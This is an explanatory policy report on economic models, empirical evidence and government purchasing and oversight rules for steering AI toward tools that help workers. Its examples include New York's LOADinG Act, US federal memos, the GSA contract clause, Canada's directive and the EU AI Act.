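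Acemoglu's equations reduce to a formula for the reward from research on assistants, divided by the reward from research on automated systems:

relative reward = c × L^(1 − 1/σ) × n^(δ − 1/σ)

where

- L is the number of handlers per engineer,
- n is how advanced the assistants are relative to the automated systems,
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between handlers and engineers,
- δ (delta), which stood for depreciation earlier, is here the strength of path dependence, from 0 upward,
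- c covers everything else, including research costs, profit margins and subsidies.

The exponent on L is the sum of the market-size effect (1) and the price effect (−1/σ). If σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger, and a large group of handlers leads to more research on assistants. Layoffs then also give developers less reason to build tools for the handlers who remain. If σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger, and more research goes to tools for the smaller group.

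### When a temporary push lasts

A lead in assistants makes further research on them more productive, but it also lowers the price of the claims that handlers settle, which reduces the profit on the next assistant. Suppose the government funds assistants until they are four times as advanced as automated systems, and then stops. If σ is 2 and c and L are both 1, the direction of research after the funding ends depends on δ.

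| Path dependence (δ) | Research productivity, assistants relative to automated systems | Profit per invention, assistants relative to automated systems | Relative reward | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.71 | Fades |
| 0.75 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 1.41 | Grows |

If path dependence is weak, developers switch to automated systems after a temporary subsidy for assistants ends, until those systems catch up, so the subsidy has no permanent effect on the balance between the two. If path dependence is strong (δ above 1/σ), developers keep working on assistants after the subsidy ends. Acemoglu treats weak path dependence as the main case. A permanent subsidy still works in that case, and path dependence magnifies its effect. With δ at 0.25, a subsidy that raises the reward for assistants by 10% leaves them 46% more advanced in the long run (1.1⁴ = 1.46).

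The hope that a temporary push could be enough comes largely from climate economics. In a 2012 model by Acemoglu and three co-authors, well-designed policy turns research toward clean energy, and the transition continues after the government relaxes it. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and renewable energy, contrasts that model with the durability of fossil fuels, which rest on decades of infrastructure, regulation, skills and past investment. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, finds that clean technologies can catch up without a "big push" when they can draw on knowledge from other fields.

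Borrowing is probably easy in AI. The same language model can power a handler's assistant and an automated claims system, so progress on one largely benefits the other. That would keep δ low and make the effects of a temporary push fade. The obstacles may be more commercial than technical. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that leading AI companies have learned to build and sell automation software to businesses, and that start-ups follow because they want to sell to the same companies or be bought by them. A few years of research grants would not change that customer base.

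### Evidence from engines and factory machines

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They sorted patents across 80 countries over several decades into "dirty" ones for combustion engines and "clean" ones for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Because car makers sell abroad, they used each firm's patents to measure its exposure to different countries' fuel prices, including tax. Firms facing higher prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms that already had many patents of either type also tended to produce more of that type.

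This is good evidence that a tax can redirect invention, but cars are an easy case because no tax targets AI that replaces workers as precisely as a fuel tax targets combustion engines. A fuel tax raises the cost of running a combustion engine whoever owns it, and a patent examiner can tell a combustion engine from a battery.

The closest equivalent of the fuel price is the wage. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, studied whether higher wages lead to more inventions that automate work. They searched European patents for words such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", identified the technical categories where these words were common, and counted every machinery patent in those categories as automation. As a check, they found that routine work had declined more in US industries that used more of this kind of machinery.

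Makers of machines care about the wages their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues estimated those wages for 3,236 firms, using wages in 41 countries weighted by where each firm had filed its earlier machinery patents. For example, if a Swiss firm had filed 60% of those patents in Germany and 40% in Italy, a 5% rise in low-skilled wages in Germany and no change in Italy would count as a 3% rise in its customers' wages. They looked at patents from 1997 to 2011 with a two-year lag, and compared firms within the same country and year so that events in a firm's home country could not explain the results.

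A 1% rise in low-skilled wages led to 2% to 5% more automation patents, so the Swiss firm would file 6% to 15% more. Patents by the same firms for other machinery did not respond, which makes it less likely that customers' growth, rather than wages, drove the result. Minimum wage increases had a similar effect on automation patents. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 increased the supply of labor and lowered its cost, foreign firms that relied more on the German market filed fewer automation patents than other foreign firms.

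These results support the idea that taxes on labor encourage inventions that automate work, but they do not imply that every payroll tax cut would discourage them. Higher wages for high-skilled workers reduced automation patents by about as much as higher wages for low-skilled workers raised them, probably because skilled workers complement the machines. A tax cut that made both groups cheaper to employ would therefore have roughly offsetting effects. A cut only for low-paid workers would avoid this offset. Removing the 7.65% employer tax on their wages would lower the cost of employing them by about 7% if their pay stayed the same. For a machine maker with a quarter of its market in the United States, that would mean roughly 4% to 9% fewer automation patents.

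Cheaper labor would also not produce more helpful tools, at least in machinery, because the number of other inventions did not change. For AI, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If AI replaces well-paid office workers, high wages for accountants or programmers might encourage automation rather than discourage it. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* calls for studies of how high-skilled wages affect AI.

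If wages do affect AI research, the effects could last longer than those of the tax breaks for equipment. Hémous and colleagues point out that adoption stops rising once every firm has a technology, whereas inventions can build on one another.

### New occupations after wartime investment

No study appears to isolate the effect of research grants on new kinds of jobs. The nearest evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US government commissioned large factories. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, examined where new occupational specialties appeared. A summary from the MIT Stone Center reports that the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the government had built plants, or 350 more people per 100,000 workers. Earlier research found that men born in those counties also went on to earn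 more, mainly because the plants brought well-paid blue-collar jobs.

Autor concludes in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* that "wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations." But the government made the investments he studied to get weapons, and it did not choose technologies for their effects on workers. The finding therefore supports public spending on large new activities more than it supports funding "worker-friendly" research. It also comes from comparing places, so some of the new work may have moved from elsewhere. An AI program would create comparable work only if it needed many people, as a large expansion of home care would but a data center would not.

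### When steering beats redistribution

If the government can redistribute income at no cost, it has no reason to steer technology, just as it has no reason to tax robots in the standard theory. Korinek and Stiglitz start from this result in *Steering Technological Progress* (2021) and ask what changes when the government cannot transfer income.

Suppose society can develop an automated system for processing claims or an assistant for claims handlers, but not both. The two would have these effects on 100 handlers who earn $50,000 each and 10 investors who receive $500,000 each.

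| Change in yearly income | Automated system | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Each handler | −$5,000 | +$3,000 |
| Each investor | +$150,000 | +$30,000 |
| Everyone together | +$1,000,000 | +$600,000 |

If money can be transferred without loss, the automated system is the better option. Moving $800,000 from investors to handlers leaves each handler $3,000 better off than before, the same as with the assistant, and investors keep $700,000 instead of $300,000. If a third of the money is lost in the transfer, delivering $800,000 costs investors $1.2 million, and the two options are equal. With larger losses, the assistant is better.

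If the government can't transfer anything, Korinek and Stiglitz derive a tax that makes firms choose as it would. In simplified form, for a small technical change, the tax per person is

τ = −average of [dᵢ × (mᵢ − 1)]

where dᵢ is what the technology adds to person i's income and mᵢ is the value of an extra dollar to that person compared with the average person. The formula taxes technologies whose gains go to people who need the money least. If a dollar is worth ten times as much to a handler as to an investor, it gives a total tax of about $1.4 million on the automated system, more than the $1 million it adds. The tax on the assistant is about $240,000, well below its gain of $600,000. These figures are only approximate, because the changes in the example are large.

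The government would have to know how each technology affects each group's income, which is difficult before anyone uses it. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek lists some things to look for, including whether customers buy much more when prices fall. Cheaper insurance claims processing may not raise demand much, since it does not increase the damage people claim for. If so, an assistant that doubles a claims handler's speed could halve the number of handlers. A tool that predicts which pipes will burst avoids this problem because it adds a new service.

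The latest version of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) adds that as technology devalues labor, steering becomes more useful only up to a threshold. Past it, steering becomes less useful and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. If wages have fallen to $5,000 a year, a tool that raises them by 10% adds only $500, while the income from machines could pay for much larger transfers. Korinek therefore recommends steering AI now to gain time to build new institutions, such as a universal income that grows with income from sources other than work. How much time this would gain depends on how quickly AI improves, and it is hard to know in advance at what wage redistribution becomes the better policy.

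### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues think policy could affect both the tools that developers build and the way employers use them.

| Direction | What the government would do | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to support tools that help staff | Both |
| Expertise in government | Set up an AI unit to advise agencies and regulators | Both |
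| Grants | Fund research on how people and AI can work together | Invention |
| Prizes | Reward competing teams for results | Invention |
| Taxes | Tax hiring, training, equipment and software equally at the margin | Both |
| Competition | Scrutinize mergers and predatory pricing by dominant AI firms | Invention |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say and limit untested or intrusive AI | Use |
| Expertise theft | Give people more control over work used to train AI | Invention |
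| Licensing | Let workers with AI tools do tasks now reserved for other professions | Use |

Acemoglu and colleagues argue for grants because researchers still know too little about combining people with AI. Some combinations perform better than a person or an AI system alone, while others perform worse. Close to 70% of Americans with new AI doctorates went into private industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. That could be true for specialized questions that companies neglect, but it is too little to change what the largest AI companies build.

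For larger projects, Acemoglu and colleagues prefer competitions like those run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The government sets a goal, such as helping new nurses recognize sepsis sooner, and lets several teams try different designs, instead of paying one supplier to make a product it has specified. Most will fail, and Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the US.

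Acemoglu's 2023 paper cites research finding that traditional Defense Department research contracts became less effective over time, while more open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations. But open-ended support gives the government less control over whether an invention helps workers. The government could address this by awarding prizes based on tests of finished tools, such as whether nurses who had used one still recognized sepsis when it was switched off.

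Governments have more power to steer AI in health care and education because they fund much of both. Public insurance programs covered $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, about 700 times the yearly federal budget for AI research. Public money also pays for 92% of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could set payment rates for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Developers could then count on hospitals having a reason to buy tools for nurses, which is another example of the market-size effect.

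A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. About 10% of American hospitals had such records before it, and nearly all did less than a decade later. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it is little evidence of whether the technology helps the people who use it. The law also promoted adoption of an existing technology rather than the invention of a new one.

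### Objections to steering

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the goal of pro-worker AI is confused. Acemoglu and colleagues want AI to expand workers' abilities and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that teaches many people to do skilled work expands their abilities but lowers the pay of those who already had the skill. Gans notes that schools do the same. People who could read and write once earned a premium that disappeared when everyone learned to, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

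Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can be good for society without being "unambiguously pro-worker", so the schooling example does not refute them, but it does show that their strictest category is a poor guide to what governments should fund. Korinek and Stiglitz's test works better because it counts both the gains to people who learn to read and the losses to the scribes, and gives more weight to whoever is poorer.

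Gans also doubts that anyone can predict a tool's effects. Acemoglu and colleagues are developing a classroom assistant, which they plan to test in India, that would analyze quizzes and suggest how a teacher could group students. They expect it to make teachers' skills more valuable. Gans replies that it might instead let more people teach well, which would help schools short of teachers but might lower the pay of experienced ones.

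*The Turing Transformation* (2023), by Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb, makes the related argument that automating one person's task can open work to many others. For example, navigation apps replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which let more people work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that American drivers earned 67% of the average worker's income in 2000 and 55% in 2018. But the number of drivers grew so much that their combined pay rose by 30% or more relative to the average. Part of that rise is not a gain, because the new drivers would otherwise have earned something elsewhere. Still, a policy that blocked the apps to protect existing drivers would have kept many people out of work they preferred.

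*The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds examples. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to careers in financial analysis. The post also argues that businesses know more than officials about which technologies will succeed. Its examples show that effects are hard to foresee, but it picks cases that turned out well, unlike that of the British weavers, whose earnings fell by two-thirds. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) goes further and rejects nearly all of the proposal, starting with the term "pro-worker", which its author compares to praising motherhood.

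Economists can justify intervening against pollution by pointing to a cost that companies do not pay. Gans's strongest objection is that he finds no equally clear reason to think markets choose the wrong AI. He sees the nine directions as a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to such a reason.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe some possible problems with the incentives to develop and use AI. Workers whose skills are essential to a profitable product can demand higher pay, so managers gain from making them replaceable even if output falls. They cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such premiums. Acemoglu's 2023 paper adds that some research areas have higher profit margins than their social value justifies, and that AI researchers may gain more prestige from matching human performance than from supporting it. A government could measure the first two problems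 without guessing which inventions will succeed, but the problem of prestige is much harder to prove.

These problems justify only some of the policies on the list. Extra pay and uneven taxes justify changing the relative cost of labor and machines, and neglected research on cooperation between people and AI justifies grants. Neither justifies loosening licensing, though that could be sensible for other reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that even the evidence that the market neglects helpful AI is mostly anecdotal. In the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they write only that market failures "may lead to underinvestment" in it.

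### One tool for cleaners

A government that funds helpful AI has to assume that developers can build "helping" into a product. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, is a useful test of that assumption. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It uses a language model to turn work orders into step-by-step prompts for each cleaner, and can explain, for example, which product removes a grease stain. It also uses a camera to check whether the work meets the contract and, if not, tells the cleaner what still needs doing.

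Acemoglu and colleagues call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker. They contrast it with Amazon Flex, the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technologically similar and that the difference is "intention rather than technology." They can't tell whether employers would eventually find Empowerment Companion more profitable as a monitoring tool.

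The camera check shows how small the difference could be between a tool that helps workers and one that harms them. If only the cleaner sees the result, it is a reminder about a missed corner. If the manager receives every result with the time and the cleaner's name, the manager can use the same check to rank cleaners and choose whom to fire. The prompts can help a new cleaner learn the job, but they can also let the employer hire untrained people and pay them less. The developer decides which settings exist, but the employer usually decides which to use, and may choose a supplier that offers more control.

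Design matters more when a tool does one narrow thing. A Chinese delivery platform added a voice chatbot that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. These couriers had completed fewer orders and received worse reviews than others with similar experience. Afterward, their reviews caught up and they outperformed other couriers overall. An employer could hardly use this tool to replace them, because people still had to deliver the food.

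The insurer's language model is at the other extreme, because it can either advise a claims handler or settle claims alone. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different way of using existing ones. Grants and prizes are therefore most useful for narrow tools like the couriers' chatbot, or for features that companies leave out, such as training exercises for new handlers. For general-purpose AI, who controls the settings matters at least as much as who funded the research. A public agency that hires a cleaning company can require in the contract that camera results go only to the cleaner, which a research grant to the developer can't guarantee.

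## Government purchasing and rules that require human oversight

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys, and its purchases may also influence what suppliers sell to everyone else. Evidence from China suggests that government contracts can change a company's commercial products, although the change there came from the data provided with the contracts rather than from their conditions. The main rules on human oversight in North America and Europe protect people's control over decisions but not their jobs. New York State's legislature, by contrast, extended a ban on replacing public employees with AI, but it twice passed requirements for human review of AI decisions and repealed them before they took effect.

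### How a public buyer can shape a product

A firm order can make a product worth developing. Suppose a company could build a training simulator for benefit claims examiners at a cost of $6 million. It sees a 40% chance that private insurers would buy the simulator, which would earn it $10 million. The expected $4 million doesn't cover the cost, so the company drops the idea. If a state agency promises an order that earns the company another $3 million, the expected total rises to $7 million and the company builds the simulator, which insurers can then buy as well.

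An agency can also specify features in the software it buys. A military service buying aircraft maintenance software could ask for an assistant that recommends tests, fills in paperwork and generates practice cases for technicians, much like the hypothetical one Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Private airlines would benefit if the supplier included those features in every copy it sold.

Whether a supplier includes a feature required by the government in the copies it sells to private customers depends on what those customers want and how much they matter to the supplier. Suppose an agency requires a screen that shows examiners the reasons for each recommendation and lets them reverse it. Suppose also that private customers dislike the screen because it slows their staff, so including it in every copy would reduce the supplier's profits from private customers by 2%.

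| | Small specialist | Large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from public agencies | $4 million | $4 million |
| Yearly profit from private customers | $6 million | $2 billion |
| Profit lost if every copy has the screen | $120,000 | $40 million |
| Yearly cost of a separate government version | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cheapest way to meet the requirement | Put it in every copy | Make a separate version |

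The specialist changes its whole product, while the large company's private customers see no change. If a separate version cost the large company more than $4 million a year, it would do better not to bid. Purchasing therefore has a strong influence on products such as benefits software or classroom tools, where public bodies are the main customers, and a weak influence on general-purpose language models. Agencies can increase their influence by using the same contract terms, so that a supplier that refuses the terms loses many customers at once.

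### Data from Chinese police contracts

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether government contracts change what AI companies sell to private customers. Chinese police forces hire companies to run facial-recognition software on video from street cameras. Companies need huge numbers of face images to train this software, and the contracts give them access to far more than they could collect themselves. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang Province called for a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

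The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. They found 1,095 that had won work from public security agencies. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They measured output using the official register on which Chinese companies must record new software.

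The study compared the change in the number of commercial products at companies whose first police contract was data-rich with the change at companies whose first contract was data-scarce. Both groups gained the money, prestige and political connections that come with a contract, so the comparison separates the effect of the data from those other benefits. The study estimated that the data led to about two more commercial products over three years.

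Companies with data-rich contracts released more government software as well as more commercial software, so police work did not crowd out their commercial work. According to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang attributes this to engineers being able to use the same algorithm in both kinds of product.

The two groups released software at similar rates before their first contracts, which supports the comparison, but companies that were about to do well could still have won the data-rich contracts. The researchers used a machine-learning program to sort products by customer, and it was right only 72% of the time, so some of the extra government software could have been counted as commercial. They report, however, that the program was very accurate on government products and conservative in labeling products as commercial.

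The study is encouraging for steering because data from public contracts helped companies make more products for private customers. It does not show whether features required by the government would also spread, because the police did not ask for any feature that private customers then received. The type of product did carry over, though. For example, Beraja and colleagues describe commercial software that follows individual shoppers around a store, which is close to what the police had bought. An agency that bought tools for training nurses might help similar tools spread to private customers, if the data and algorithms were as easy to reuse. Beraja and colleagues note that earlier research on government demand found that companies tended to specialize in what the government had ordered.

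### US federal purchasing

The US government has largely closed this channel for its own data. The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 3, 2025), requires contracts to permanently bar suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercial AI unless the agency explicitly agrees. An agency could still reward developers with its consent, for example by sharing old case files only with those who build tools for caseworkers. The ban protects citizens' privacy, so agencies would have to weigh that against the benefit to workers.

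The memos replaced guidance from the Biden administration and aimed to speed up adoption. When the White House (2025) announced them, federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow progress. Since the end of September 2025, M-25-22 has applied to new solicitations and to extensions of older contracts. It doesn't cover national security systems, common commercial products that include some AI (such as a word processor that corrects grammar), or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. An agency that hires a company to process claims might therefore receive work done by AI that the memo doesn't cover.

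M-25-21 requires human oversight only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the primary basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, benefits, job or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who run them, and provide human oversight and intervention suited to the use. Agencies can waive these practices, but according to Mondaq's *White House unveils updated AI guidelines for federal agencies*, they must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly.

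Whether the rules apply depends largely on whether AI is the "primary" basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But if software ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews only the top ten, the manager chooses who gets the job after the ranking has already eliminated the other 490. The "primary" threshold gives agencies a reason to keep a person in the process, but also a reason to overstate that person's role.

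### Bargaining over a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 writing standard terms for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have gone into every solicitation and contract for AI. In June, GSA narrowed it to language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA changed it again after more than 75 comments, and the revised version became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026.

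The clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure their models to prioritize accuracy and objectivity on factual questions (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This requirement reaches further into product design than any other US rule discussed here. A company that trains one model for all its customers can't easily meet it for the government alone, so it could affect everyone who uses the model.

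That requirement comes from a dispute about politics, not work. A 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and earlier drafts banned "partisan or ideological judgments". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who considers the changes a sign that the original requirement was unworkable. The clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds unclear. The Defense Department sent its own buyers guidance on the same directives in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

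A government could use the same type of clause to require models that explain their recommendations to staff. But the terms Will describes give power to the agency rather than to its employees. The government can suspend a model at any time, and suppliers have seven days to report any material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. Will mentions no duty to let a caseworker see the reasons for an output or reverse it.

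The negotiations also show suppliers' bargaining power. GSA dropped the clause's application to AI that contractors use only internally. It also limited what a supplier owes for shutting down a system after a contract ends for cause to 25% of the order. The data company Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the public market. A government that adds requirements to protect workers can expect similar pressure, and the suppliers it most needs will have the most influence.

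### New York's LOADinG Act

New York State first tried to protect both human control over decisions and jobs. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), or LOADinG Act, covered any software that state agencies used to automate, support or replace human decisions about public benefits or people's rights, safety or welfare. Because it included software that only supports a decision, an agency could not have avoided the law by having an employee sign off. Unlike the federal purchasing memo, it also covered anyone acting on an agency's behalf.

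Agencies could not use or buy such a system without "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use, and have the authority to approve, deny or change any decision. Before using the system, an agency had to test it for accuracy and bias in an assessment signed by at least one person responsible for the review. It had to publish the assessment and repeat it at least every two years. If the assessment found discrimination, the agency had to stop using the system.

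The act also banned agencies from using these systems to dismiss employees, cut their hours or pay, or take over their existing duties. The human review requirement would have started in December 2025, but legislators rewrote the act in February 2025. According to the bill text from the New York State Senate, the rewrite removed the assessments, the definition of meaningful human review and the ban on buying systems without it. It kept the job protections and added a public inventory of state AI systems.

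In June 2025 the legislature voted 59 to 0 in the Senate and 143 to 2 in the Assembly to bring back the assessments and some human review (LegiScan, *NY S07599*). NYSUT (2025), the statewide teachers' union, supported the expansion on the grounds that the February amendment had been a "first step" that required human review, although the amendment had removed that requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the expansion in December 2025, but another amendment repealed its review and assessment rules in February 2026, again before they took effect.

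| | 2024 act | February 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of decisions | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on displacing staff and transferring their existing duties | State agencies | State agencies | Also school districts and public universities | Also counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges |
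| Ban on giving AI future duties that staff would ordinarily do | Yes | No | No | No |

*New York's LOADinG Act*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors smaller government, traces this history and argues that an accountability law became a job-protection law. New York's governor and legislative leaders often settle such changes privately, so there is little public record of why the review rules kept disappearing. The current version expires on July 1, 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026).

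### What the job protections allow

The ban on transferring existing duties is much stricter than a ban on layoffs because it applies even if nobody loses a job or hours. If five of a benefits agency's 50 examiners retire, the agency can't give their cases to an AI model, since examiners currently do that work.

Since February 2025 the law has not protected duties that employees might have taken on in the future, so an agency may be able to use AI for work that nobody was already doing, such as searching old records for people who never claimed a benefit they were entitled to. Acemoglu and colleagues hope for this kind of use when it creates work for people, for example in contacting the people it finds and helping them apply. In this respect the current law is better designed than the original, which could have blocked such projects.

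The definition of AI makes the protection uneven, however. It covers only systems that affect the public's safety, welfare or rights, so software that replaces a bookkeeper in an agency's back office may not count. It also excludes basic automation and programs that follow fixed rules, so an agency could replace clerks with a conventional program but not with a language model that does the same work.

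The Manhattan Institute objects that the law blocks AI where it is most useful, and that vague terms such as "displacement" will lead cautious managers to avoid it. It cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14%, and a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. Both tools help people do their jobs, so the gains do not require giving a whole job to a machine. But a drafting tool does take over part of an employee's duties, and no court has decided whether that counts as displacement. The institute has found no formal disputes under the law, though complaints can remain private for a year or more. In a similar case not brought under the law, a union filed a complaint in 2025 because the Nassau County district attorney's office had automated data entry and reduced employees' overtime.

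The ban on transferring duties also indirectly protects human control to some extent. If examiners now decide claims, an agency can't hand those decisions to a model. But the right belongs to the employees, who can complain through their unions. A claimant wrongly rejected by an AI system no longer has a statutory right to human review under this act.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires human involvement in higher-stakes decisions. It applies when a federal department uses software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious the effects could be and how easily the government could reverse them. The software may make decisions without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but not at levels III and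 IV, where the department must define where people take part.

The department publishes the results, explains decisions to the people affected and gives them a way to challenge the outcome. If it buys the software, it must keep the right to inspect and test it, and a supplier has to accept this condition to win the contract. The directive does not stop a department from using low-level systems to replace clerks.

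Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most specific about design. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits and those that employers use to hire or manage staff. Suppliers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
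- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 covers private as well as public customers, so a supplier can't avoid it by making a separate government version. It would apply when an insurer uses AI to price life or health insurance, but not when it uses AI to settle claims for burst pipes, because the high-risk list doesn't include that use.

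The act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment, unless they profile people. This exemption makes assistive tools cheaper to sell than systems that make decisions, so it may steer developers slightly toward helping workers. Like the word "primary" in the American memo, it also gives companies a reason to describe their systems as assistance.

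Most suppliers assess for themselves whether their products comply, and national authorities can investigate and impose fines. The EU originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as benefits and hiring software.

Public buyers can act before that date. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses that agencies can attach to AI purchases. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn duties in the act, including human oversight, into contractual obligations that the buyer can enforce. They are voluntary, so their influence on how AI is designed depends on how many agencies use them.

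### The rules compared

| Rule | When it applies | What the person must be able to do | Who checks | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2024 act (review rules never took effect) | Software makes or supports decisions on benefits, rights, safety or welfare | Understand the system and approve, deny or change any decision | The agency, through published assessments | Control and jobs |
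| New York's current act | AI that affects the public would displace public employees or take over their existing duties | Not specified | Employees and unions, through complaints | Jobs |
| US memo M-25-21 | AI is the primary basis for a significant federal decision | Oversee and intervene, as suits the use | The agency, with waivers reported to OMB | Control |
| GSA clause | Federal contracts for language models | Not specified, but the agency can suspend the model | The agency | The agency's control over the supplier |
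| Canada's directive | Software makes or supports federal administrative decisions | Take part in decisions at levels III and IV | The department, through published assessments | Control |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system is on the market, with duties due in December 2027 | Understand, override and stop the system | The supplier, then national authorities | Control |

None of the rules that protect human control sets a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Suppose a benefits agency has 50 examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year and together decide 100,000 claims, an average of 54 minutes per claim. The agency then buys a model that recommends decisions. If reviewers spend six minutes on each recommendation, the agency needs about six reviewers. If they spend 30 seconds, it needs one part-time reviewer. In both cases a trained person with the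 authority to say no approves every decision, but the rule doesn't save most of the examiners' jobs. Experiments would be needed to show whether the faster reviewer would catch many of the model's mistakes.

A time requirement would make review more than a formality but also raise its cost. Reviewing 100,000 claims a year takes 10,000 hours at six minutes each, compared with about 830 at 30 seconds. Spending six minutes on every routine approval would delay payments to people who qualify. Canada's levels are a reasonable compromise because they keep human time for decisions that are serious or hard to reverse, if departments rate their own systems honestly.

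### Audits and compliance

The available audits suggest that agencies often have principles but no procedures. New York's LOADinG Act no longer contains its review rules, and for people claiming benefits it now matters less than a state administrative policy, New York State ITS's *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). According to a summary in ECOS's *Catching the AI Wave* (2024), the policy requires agencies to consider human oversight and does not allow automated systems to make final decisions.

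In April 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how four agencies applied the state's AI policy. Government Technology reports that he found that the eight-page policy gave little detailed guidance and had two sentences on managing bias, and that the state had no inventory of its AI systems. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had a policy requiring review, but no specific procedures to enforce it, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025). The Manhattan Institute adds that the state had no process for monitoring whether agencies met the human-oversight requirements. The state has since published an inventory.

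Local government has been slow too. DiNapoli criticized New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in 2023, and a follow-up three years later found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, and they must judge whether each one is high-impact. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors have trouble following AI guidance on top of ordinary purchasing rules, especially when deciding at what stage to assess a system's risks. An assessment done after the contract is signed can't influence the design, so this confusion makes purchasing less useful for steering AI.

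### Preferences for suppliers that keep human staff

Governments could also favor suppliers that employ people. The closest American proposal is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025. It would create a public list of companies that move call centers abroad and give other companies a preference in federal contracts. It would also require businesses to tell callers when they are talking to an AI system and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

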